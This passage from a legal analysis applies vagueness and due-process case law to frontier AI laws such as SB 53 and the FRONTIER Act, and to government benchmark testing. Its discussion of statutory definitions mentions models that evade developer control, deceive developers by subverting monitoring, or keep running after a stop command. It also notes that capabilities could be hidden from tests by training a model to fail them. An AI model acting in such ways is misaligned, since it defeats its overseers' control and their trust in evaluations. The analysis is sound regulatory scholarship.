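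Marshall explained that vague laws trap people who had no fair warning and leave basic policy to police officers, judges and juries, who decide case by case. When a vague law touches on speech, he added, people also keep quiet about things they are free to say. The Rockford ordinance avoided these problems because the city had to prove that the defendant wilfully made noise that caused actual or imminent disruption of normal school activity. A court could hear evidence on whether lessons had stopped.

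The Virginia Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Tanner v. City of Virginia Beach* (2009). The city prohibited "unreasonably loud, disturbing and unnecessary noise", and police had repeatedly cited a nightclub on the ground floor of a hotel. A police captain testified that officers judged noise by their background, experience and "knowledge of the dynamics of the moment". He had also introduced a second standard, whether an officer could hear the club from across the street. The trial judge found the enforcement "selective and uneven". The city argued that the ordinance was objective because it referred to "reasonable persons", but the Virginia court held that this left each officer to decide which people were reasonable and what would annoy them. It struck down the whole ordinance. Less than a month later, the city adopted a night-time rule for restaurants that banned sound that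 exceeded 75 decibels or was plainly audible 50 feet from the walls.

Other courts have upheld noise laws that set no decibel limit. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on "loud and raucous" noise from vehicles with loudspeakers. In *People v. Bakolas* (1983), New York's highest court upheld a state ban on "unreasonable noise", which applied only to people who meant to disturb the public or were reckless about it. A drafter who leaves out the decibel figure therefore risks having the rule struck down, but a court may still uphold it.

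A number can also be hard to apply. *Noise Ordinances Being Struck Down Post-Tanner*, by the law firm Sands Anderson, points out that a decibel limit is objective, yet an average person may find it no easier to understand than "reasonable". Someone playing music at home seldom owns a sound meter. AI developers, by contrast, can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, according to *Legal Considerations*, so they can know early whether a compute threshold will cover the model. But a developer can learn a model's benchmark score only after building the model, and only if it knows how the government will run the test.

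### Businesses, civil penalties and intent

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and coloured rolling papers, asked which items the ordinance covered. The village attorney advised the owner to clear one section of the store, and the owner did so but then sued. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained why businesses get less protection from vague laws than individuals do. Economic regulation often covers a narrow subject. Businesses have to plan their conduct anyway, so a court can expect them to read the relevant law first. They may also be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. Flipside could have petitioned the village for an interpretation before suing.

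The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, because they are less severe than a criminal conviction. It is more lenient too when a law requires intent, because people are less likely to break such a law without realising. For example, a retailer "marketed" a pipe for drug use by choosing to display it beside drug literature, so it was unlikely to break that part of the ordinance unknowingly. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes these distinctions as "blunt categorizations", with courts stricter on criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and more lenient on civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require intent.

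A large AI developer facing a civil penalty seems to belong in the lenient category. But a challenger would argue that SB 53's publication duties affect speech and deserve the stricter treatment. A business regulation also failed recently despite its civil penalties.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act prohibits online businesses from using a child's personal information in a way that the business "knows, or has reason to know, is materially ..." to the child's health or well-being. Penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided in March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, kept this provision and several others on hold because the challenger was likely to show that they were vague. The state offered clear examples of harm, such as connecting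 a child with an abuser. The court was more concerned about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, any of which might or might not be "material". Since the Act referred to "a child", a service with millions of young users could be liable for the reaction of any one of them.

California argued that the words "reason to know" fixed the problem. The judges disagreed, because a knowledge requirement helps only if it is clear what a business has to know. A shopkeeper can have reason to know a fact, such as that a customer will use a chemical to make drugs. But a business that knows how much sleep a child is losing still can't tell whether a regulator will consider the loss "material".

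The state also argued that "best interests of children", which appears elsewhere in the Act, had a settled meaning in custody cases. The Ninth Circuit replied that a family judge applies the phrase to one child after hearing detailed evidence, while a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. An AI law that borrowed a term such as "reasonable care" from cases about individual accidents could face a similar objection, though that term has a much longer history in business regulation.

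### Risk in a real case and in an imagined one

AI laws often refer to risk. In the leading case on vague risk standards, Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. A federal statute raised the sentence for that crime from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition of that term ended with a catch-all for any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors said that Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified.

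The Supreme Court's earlier decisions required a judge to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide how dangerous that was, rather than look at what Johnson had done with the shotgun. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), Justice Scalia's majority opinion identified two uncertainties in this test. Judges did not know how to find the ordinary case, and might use statistics, a survey or instinct. They also did not know how much risk was enough, because the statute's own examples, such as burglary and extortion, varied so much. Scalia thought that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they made the clause void.

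He used attempted burglary as an example. In an earlier case, the majority had imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent encounter following, while the dissent had imagined the homeowner shouting from a window and the burglar running away. Nothing in the statute showed which scenario to use. The Court had already tried four times to settle what the clause meant, and it treated its failures as evidence of vagueness.

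In *Johnson*, the government warned that dozens of other laws used phrases like "substantial risk" and would be struck down too. The Court said that it did not generally doubt those laws, because almost all of them applied the standard to what a particular person did on a particular occasion. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court extended *Johnson* to a deportation law because it too judged risk by an imagined ordinary case and did not clearly define the level of risk it covered. Deportation is a civil consequence, but an unusually severe one, so the case does not mean that an ordinary fine would get the same scrutiny.

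By analogy, an AI law is safer if it tests the risk from a particular model, as its developer built and released it, than if it tests how a typical model of that kind would behave. A May 2024 draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to the second approach. *Legal Considerations* quotes a provision covering any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one from an earlier year, on whatever benchmarks were in common use. Legislators later replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

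*Johnson* also made it easier to challenge a law as a whole. Flipside had lost partly because it could not show that the ordinance was vague in every application. Scalia wrote that a vague provision does not become constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. The Court had once struck down a law that prohibited grocers from charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would clearly have been unreasonable. So a state could not save a vague AI statute merely by pointing to a model that had helped someone build a weapon.

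### When the rule leaves out the set-up

Fair notice matters most for a rule that is valid but incomplete. General Electric drained old transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, and rinsed them with solvent. The EPA's regulations required the company to burn the waste. General Electric first distilled the dirty solvent so that it could reuse the clean part, then burned the PCBs that remained. The EPA decided that the distillation was illegal and fined the company $25,000.

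In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its regulations as permissible but cancelled General Electric's fine. The test was whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not have, because the text was unclear and the EPA's own regional offices had disagreed about it.

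The same court applied this rule to a product test in *United States v. Chrysler* (1998). NHTSA, the car-safety agency that had lost the crash-dummy case in 1972, wanted Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars because a seat-belt anchorage had failed its strength test. The test used a "pelvic body block", a form that stands in for a person's hips while a machine pulls on the belt. The standard did not specify where to place the block. The car passed when Chrysler placed it against the back of the seat but failed when NHTSA's laboratory placed it further forward.

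A lower court had ordered the recall and fined Chrysler $800,000. The appeals court reversed, holding that the government could not treat the cars as non-compliant because NHTSA had not said beforehand that it required its position for the block. NHTSA could have required that position with notice, and the court did not decide that the position was a bad one or that the test was unreliable. The court applied the notice requirement to the recall as well as to the fine because a recall is also expensive.

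This is probably the older case closest to a dispute over an AI evaluation. Suppose a regulation barred the release of any model that solved more than 20% of the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark. The developer lets its model try each task once, with no internet access, and records 15%. The regulator allows ten attempts with a full set of hacking tools and records 40%. Both results may be accurate. If the regulation didn't specify the number of attempts or the tools, the developer could make the same argument Chrysler made about the block, even though the criterion is an objective capability score.

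The regulator might answer that a capability rule concerns the model's best performance, so the developer should have expected a vigorous attempt to bring it out. That answer would be stronger if the regulator had published guidance on elicitation, since the court in *General Electric* was willing to consider an agency's public statements outside the regulation. But a tester can always add more attempts or better tools, so "best performance" has no natural limit, and the regulator would have to say where its testing stops.

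### Can a law simply require reasonable conduct?

Courts have upheld some very general standards. Between 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times. They stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a 1914 statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required.

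In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let the case go ahead. It held that Wyndham was not entitled to "ascertainable certainty" about the FTC's views, because the FTC was not asking the court to defer to an FTC interpretation of the statute. Judges would interpret the statute themselves, so Wyndham needed only fair notice of what it might mean. Congress had defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A company could foresee that a court might apply this cost-benefit test to poor security, especially after the first break-in. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had left out firewalls at critical points and allowed easily guessed passwords.

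*Wyndham* is good evidence that Congress could require "reasonable" safeguards for AI models without listing them. It may help the government even more since *Loper Bright*. If judges always interpret the statute themselves, the Third Circuit's reasoning suggests that the easier notice test should apply more often. But Wyndham's conduct was far from the borderline, and three break-ins had caused measurable losses. A developer whose model had harmed no one would have a better argument that it couldn't tell how much protection was enough.

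The FTC did less well against LabMD, a medical laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The agency ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security had been unfair under the statute. It still set the order aside, because the order did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, a judge would have to choose between experts who disagreed about what was reasonable, and could end up managing the company's security through repeated hearings.

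The two rulings are compatible because one concerned a statute and the other an order. A legislature can set a general standard and let courts work out its meaning over many cases. An agency that orders one company to change its conduct, with penalties if it doesn't, must specify the change. An order to "ensure that the model does not deceive its developer" would be hard to defend under *LabMD*, while an order to keep a named model off the market until it passed a specified test would at least be clear.

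SB 53 relies partly on frameworks that large developers write for themselves. A developer would have trouble arguing that a promise it wrote is too vague. But if the developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the state would have difficulty proving what was appropriate.

### The wording of frontier AI laws

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer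 or user.

These figures avoid the main problem in *NetChoice*, where harm could mean anything from exploitation to hurt feelings. The probability is still uncertain, because "material" does not correspond to any percentage and there is no long record of such disasters from which to calculate one. A challenger would compare this estimate with the imagined burglary in *Johnson*. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer has to imagine the disaster but can test the model it has built.

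This uncertainty has limited consequences because SB 53 regulates what large developers publish about catastrophic risk and does not prohibit the risk itself. Its ban on false statements also exempts some statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Vagueness matters more for the duty to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. As in Rockford, an observable consequence makes up for a loose term. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer can check its logs to see whether a model switched off a monitor, but not whether the chance of 50 deaths has materially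 increased. The risk requirement is probably the easiest part of the definition to attack, although removing it would broaden the duty to include trivial deceptions. A company in doubt can also file a report, which costs far less than holding back a product.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with text dated 22 July, copies much of this wording, including the figures and the reference to "evading control" of a developer or user. But its definition of a critical safety incident lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring death or injury, and it does not define control. If an AI agent carried on with a task for a minute after its user told it to stop, this would not be a reportable loss of control under SB 53 unless someone was hurt. Under the federal text it might be, and careful engineers could disagree. Restoring the injury requirement would make the text clearer,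 but officials would hear about fewer warning signs. A definition based on observable events, such as a model continuing to run for a stated time after a shutdown command, could be clear and still give officials early warning.

A second phrase in the bill, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. Independent organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, would check whether the largest developers achieved those levels. Mitigation is acceptable if it reduces a model's catastrophic risk enough that the anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. The *Wyndham* court accepted a cost-benefit test, but that case involved injuries that had already happened. Under the bill, both the benefits and the risks are predictions, and there is no method for comparing a medical discovery with a small chance of mass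 death.

The licensing rules would reduce the problem. An applicant has to submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the department has to find them adequate before granting a licence, so both would know the method in advance. However, the *FRONTIER Act* also requires rules for revoking a licence if models that the organisation verified turn out not to have reached acceptable levels. An organisation is exempt if it spotted the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. But one that followed its approved plan and missed the problem could still lose its licence, and its lawyers would argue that the plan was the only standard it had been given.

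Amendments made New York's RAISE Act less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". *Johnson* suggests that such a phrase can be valid when a court applies it to a particular release. Even so, the ban would have made a company's right to sell its product depend on the word "unreasonable". After an agreement with the governor, the amendments dropped the ban and brought the definitions close to California's. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, so they have less time than in California to decide whether an unclear event qualifies.

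The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. That objection is about breadth rather than vagueness, since a clear law can still cover too much. Breadth is mainly a policy objection unless the law also restricts speech. The ban would be open to a vagueness challenge if developers could not tell whether a system had one of the traits, and a court would judge this strictly if the penalty was criminal. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need to define clearly what it covers, since developers already use models to write code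 for new models.

### xAI's lawsuits in California and Colorado

Companies have begun to bring vagueness claims against state AI laws, though the first claims concern training data and discrimination, not dangerous capabilities. In its challenge to California's training-data law, xAI argued that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its open-ended list of required disclosures left companies unsure how to comply fully. The judge refused to block the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty. The judge also said in the order that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive.

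This was a preliminary ruling on a thin record. The judge left open whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from others, because xAI had not said that it ran any. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that there was still no decision ten days later. Much of the outside interest in the appeal concerns free speech. For example, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief urging the court to review accurate commercial disclosures leniently.

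In April 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* lists the terms xAI called inadequately defined, including "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination". xAI also argued that the Attorney General's exclusive power to enforce the law made arbitrary enforcement more likely. No court ruled on the claim that spring. In late April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, to give the state time to write regulations or change the law (HR Dive, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order protected xAI from penalties for alleged violations until two weeks after a decision on an injunction.

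The California judge's point about "dataset" could matter in a dispute over SB 53. A company whose published framework explained how its staff would recognise a "loss of control" would have a harder time arguing in court that the phrase has no clear meaning.

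## What can a company demand before a test result binds it?

A developer may understand a rule and still believe the government scored its model wrongly. If the government issues an order based on that score, procedural due process lets the developer contest the result, but the procedure can range from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. Precise criteria tend to shorten the hearing, but the developer still needs to see how the government reached its result. That need conflicts with good reasons for keeping AI test questions secret.

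A company that objects to a general rule must make its case while the agency is writing it. Even a company named in an order must have something to lose that the law recognises. A US developer currently needs no licence to release a model, so an order stopping a release would restrict its existing freedom to do business. If Congress introduced licensing, developers would have a legal claim to a licence if the statute said that the department "shall" license any model below a stated score. If it said that the department "may" license models it considers safe, they might have only a hope of getting one, which courts don't usually protect.

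### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded that he had recovered. He had filled in a questionnaire and replied by letter to the agency's tentative findings. He could get a hearing before an administrative law judge only after the payments stopped, and a decision would normally take more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to a hearing before his benefits ended.

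The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much extra steps would reduce it, and the burden those steps would place on the government and the public. Eldridge's loss was serious, but he would receive the missed payments if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited for a decision.

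The kind of evidence also mattered, because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can dispute in writing, while welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge's representative could also read the whole file. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing to indications that the family had lost its home and was sleeping in one bed. The majority, however, designed the procedure for most cases rather than for rare exceptions.

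The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Reversals were as high as 58.6% of appealed decisions but as low as 3.3% of all denials. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. An AI regulator could report a similarly reassuring rate by including every test result that no developer had challenged.

### An order to delay a release

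Suppose a statute lets an agency delay the release of any model that solves more than 20% of the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark. The agency tests a model, records 23%, and orders the developer to wait 90 days.

The developer could lose a great deal of money and, unlike Eldridge, would probably never recover it, because the federal government pays damages only where Congress has agreed to it. Rivals might also release better models in the meantime. But a large company would not face hardship as severe as that of a family without food. The length of a wrongful loss also matters under *Mathews*, so a 90-day delay with a ruling on objections within two weeks would be easier to defend than an open-ended delay.

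A count of solved tasks is more like a medical report than a witness's story, so written objections from the developer's engineers would probably reveal more errors than a day of cross-examination. A second test might reveal more still. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the limit is 20%, and the model's true success rate is 18%. Chance alone would put its score above the limit in about one run in four. If the agency had to confirm the result with a second, independent run, both scores would exceed the limit only about once in sixteen. The drawback is that a model with a true rate of 25% would avoid a confirmed result above the limit about 28% of the time, compared with 15% under a single run. A retest would still address the most likely kind of mistake far more directly than a hearing would.

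A finding about a model's disposition is harder to settle on paper. If the agency delayed the model for tending to deceive its testers, the developer and the agency would argue about what a transcript meant and whether the testers had steered the model towards the answer they expected. That is closer to the disputes over credibility in *Goldberg*, so the developer would have a stronger case for questioning the testers in person.

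The government's interest could justify acting before a hearing, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let a city destroy food it considered rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. The same reasoning would support a short emergency delay while the agency considered the developer's objections. The agency would still have to explain its order, and lack of notice contributed to a due process ruling for Anthropic in 2026. For the 90-day order, a court would probably require written reasons, access to the data behind the score, time to reply and a prompt hearing afterwards, but not a trial beforehand.

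### Why precise criteria shorten the hearing

In 1962 Congress began requiring new drugs to be effective as well as safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to withdraw approval from drugs that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and about 4,000 drugs approved under the old law were still on sale. Its regulations defined a proper study, and the FDA refused to hold a hearing if a manufacturer's evidence plainly fell short of them. The maker of Lutrexin lost its approval for the drug without a hearing.

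In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, Incorporated* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the FDA to deny a hearing when it was clear from the start that nothing the company had submitted could meet the standard. The Court considered this appropriate because the regulations had turned a broad statutory phrase into detailed guidelines. But Hynson itself won a hearing because the Court agreed that it had submitted enough to deserve one.

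In a footnote, Justice Douglas also distinguished precise regulations from those that call for discretion or subjective judgment. An official can usually tell from the papers whether a study had a control group, but deciding whether the researchers chose suitable patients takes judgment, and a company may need a hearing to argue the point. An AI rule could be similarly precise if it required three runs of a named benchmark by an accredited laboratory. If a developer submitted only one run, the agency could reject the application without a hearing. Doing so would be riskier under a rule that required "adequate elicitation", even though that phrase concerns a capability.

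A rule can also remove a question from individual hearings. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits at about age 50 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. Until 1978, an expert would have testified at her hearing about whether there were jobs she could do, but critics complained that these experts treated similar people differently. The government replaced much of their testimony with a published grid that listed an answer for each combination of a claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience.

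In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the grid. Campbell was entitled to present evidence at a hearing about what she could do, because that was a fact about her. But the number of suitable jobs in the national economy was the same for everyone, so the government could settle it once by rule instead of arguing it again in more than a quarter of a million hearings a year.

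An AI agency could use the same method to decide that any model above a stated score was too dangerous to release without safeguards. A developer could later dispute its own model's score, but it could object to the threshold only while the agency was writing the rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has said that a clear rule covers the wrong cases if it is badly drafted, while a vaguer rule may be better aimed but easier for officials to misapply.

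*Heckler* allows exceptions. Officials could not apply the grid to someone whose abilities it described inaccurately, and the Court noted that its earlier decisions had also let applicants show that a rule should not apply to them. An AI threshold that gave companies no way to argue for an exception would be harder to defend. The Court did not decide Campbell's constitutional argument, because her lawyers had not made it in the lower court.

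Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, objected that nobody had told Campbell that her case depended on whether she could do "light work", or that this meant lifting up to 20 pounds. A developer could be in the same position if an agency told it that its model had failed but didn't identify the task or the limit.

### A score that nobody could reproduce

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district graded many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings. A result below −2 earned the lowest rating. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

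SAS treated its source code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see it. The district did not audit the scores, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having seen far more of the code than a teacher could. A known error could go uncorrected, because the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

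The teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their due process claim before trial. The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). In that case, two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed when they wanted their own tests. Although the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, an appeals court held that due process also required giving them their own chance to test the samples.

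Houston replied that the Constitution could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district also argued that nobody needed to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". But a teacher who scored −2.01 received a worse rating than one who scored −1.99, although the difference meant nothing. An AI threshold works the same way, so small errors matter most for models close to it.

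The teachers lost their other claims. The judge held that a government may rationally use a "blunt" measure, and that a clear rule does not become vague because it is prone to error. The surviving claim concerned whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated the scores correctly, not whether the scores measured good teaching. A developer that relied on this case could demand the means to repeat a benchmark, but the case would help it less in arguing that the benchmark was unrepresentative of real attacks.

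This was one trial court's decision that the claim could proceed, and other courts need not follow it. The parties settled in October 2017. According to a union announcement republished by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

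The weight a score carries also matters. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing because the score did not decide the sentence. An agency regulating AI might likewise argue that its benchmark is one factor among several. Houston's school district tried that argument, but the judge did not believe a hearing officer could freely ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

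### Disclosing the test before making the rule

When rules are precise, much of the argument over them happens during rulemaking, so companies need to see the agency's evidence then. In 1971 the EPA limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, relying on tests at working plants to show that kilns could meet the limit. Manufacturers could comment only on a summary of the results. The EPA released the details in April 1972, four months after it had adopted the rule.

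Ralph Striker, an engineer, then checked the main test, which came from a plant in Pennsylvania. The EPA had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton. Striker argued that the reported gas flow could not be right given the amount of rock fed into the kiln, and estimated the true emissions at about 0.404 pounds per ton, well above the new limit. The EPA added his analysis to the record without answering it.

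In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal wrote that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency". The EPA did not have to answer every complaint, but it had to answer one that explained why an error could have changed the result. The court also questioned the EPA's use of samples lasting no more than 30 minutes to support a standard it would enforce using two-hour averages. An agency regulating AI would face a similar question if it set a threshold using simple automated prompts and then enforced it using a team of expert hackers.

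After disclosure, the EPA answered the criticisms, and the same court upheld the standards in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

The legal basis for the disclosure duty is contested. In a 2008 case, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the duty had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. He also thought it conflicted with *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court told judges not to invent extra procedures for agencies. The majority applied the duty anyway. If the Supreme Court ever abandoned the duty, companies would have less chance to examine a benchmark while an agency was writing it into a rule. A company that faced an individual order could still rely on due process.

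### The case for secret questions

AI test questions lose their value when they leak. If the answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce them instead of working them out, which inflates its score. On tests of dangerous capabilities, leaks can also lower scores, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail or refuse those particular tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact.

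Some test questions would be dangerous to publish even if publishing them didn't affect scores. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot the growth of a pathogen needs an answer key, which would help someone trying to grow one. A cyberattack test may contain unrepaired software flaws.

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979), a union wanted to see the aptitude tests that some workers had failed. The Supreme Court held that the board should not have ordered the employer to give the questions directly to the union, because leaks could have made the tests useless. An earlier proposal in the case would have sent the questions to a psychologist of the union's choice. This was a labour-law dispute, so it does not settle what due process requires, but it suggests that a right to contest a test need not include a personal copy of it. Similarly, in *Mathews*, Eldridge could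 not personally read the medical reports in his file, but any representative he chose could, and the Court did not consider the restriction significant.

### Ways to check a secret test

An agency can publish much of what a developer needs, including the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring method and the test's error rates, without revealing any questions. It can also release sample questions from the same pool and keep the rest for the official test. Developers could then try out the set-up and find faults in the scoring, though they still could not verify their result on the unreleased questions.

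A court can issue a protective order that limits who sees those questions and what they may do with them. Such orders work reasonably well for lawyers and outside experts but less well for the developer's own engineers. The engineers are the most likely to notice that a tester used the wrong settings, but they cannot forget the questions when they return to work.

Test questions are harder for a company to obtain if they are classified. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a company ordered by the president to sell wind farms near a military site had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. A developer judged by a classified benchmark might therefore learn its model's score and the general method but not see the tasks.

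A retest by an independent laboratory would avoid much of this conflict. Federal drug-testing rules for transport workers already provide for one. The collector divides each urine sample in two, and a worker who fails has 72 hours to request a test of the other part at a second certified laboratory. For an AI model, the second laboratory would need an unchanged copy of the model, the secret questions, and all the first laboratory's tools and scoring code. The expert's failure in Houston shows why partial access would not be enough. The developer could suggest settings without seeing the questions.

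A second laboratory would still repeat any mistake in the questions themselves, such as a wrong answer key. The developer would therefore need an outside expert with security clearance to read the disputed tasks and the model's answers. This combination of safeguards would be easy to justify under *Mathews* because it targets likely errors and imposes a small burden compared with a delayed release. An agency that refused all of these safeguards and relied on the score alone would be in much the same position as Houston's school district, although courts might give it more latitude if national security were at stake.

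### When a fine requires a jury

An agency that wants to fine a developer may have to go to court first. The Securities and Exchange Commission imposed a $300,000 penalty on the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and an investment firm after a fraud hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment gave them the right to a jury trial, because the charge resembled common-law fraud and the fine served to punish.

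The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace-safety rules that had no traditional equivalent. A fine for releasing a model above a technical threshold looks more like the fines in that case, while a fine for lying about test results looks more like the one in *Jarkesy*. *Jarkesy* does not cover an order that only delays a release. It also does not apply to California's SB 53, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts.

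In a federal jury case, the developer could ask for documents about the test and question the people who ran it. If the agency refused to show the test questions even to an outside expert under a protective order, it might have to drop the fine.

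## Who may set the test, and how quickly may it change?

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so an agency with a sound test, a clear rule and a fair hearing procedure can still lose in court if no statute lets it impose the test. The agency also has to keep the test current. New models can make a benchmark obsolete within months, and amending a federal rule usually takes longer.

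### How long a rule takes

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally go through notice and comment to make or amend a binding rule. It publishes a proposal, gives the public time to respond, answers the comments, publishes the final text, and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agencies' estimates of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The FDA put its average at 3.5 years, and the Department of Transportation put its average at 1.5. For rules with large economic effects, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

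AI companies work to a much shorter timetable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", which means that following them would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Van Arsdale and Frazier mention an agency that relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of certain crops, since nobody could predict the market and the weather a month ahead. An AI agency could make a similar argument for adjusting a pass mark after a new model came out. But the crop limits only changed a figure within an existing scheme. An agency choosing its first benchmark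 would have a weaker case for the exception, because it would usually have time to consult.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives a more recent example, from October 2023, when the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. This is a weak precedent for AI testing, because export-control law already exempts such rules from most of the Act's procedures. Congress would have to write a similar exemption into a testing statute. Congress could also authorise "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public comments on them, or waive the White House review.

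Skipping public comment also hurts the agency, because companies would first raise a benchmark's flaws in court, when the agency could no longer answer them in its record.

### The supercomputer limits

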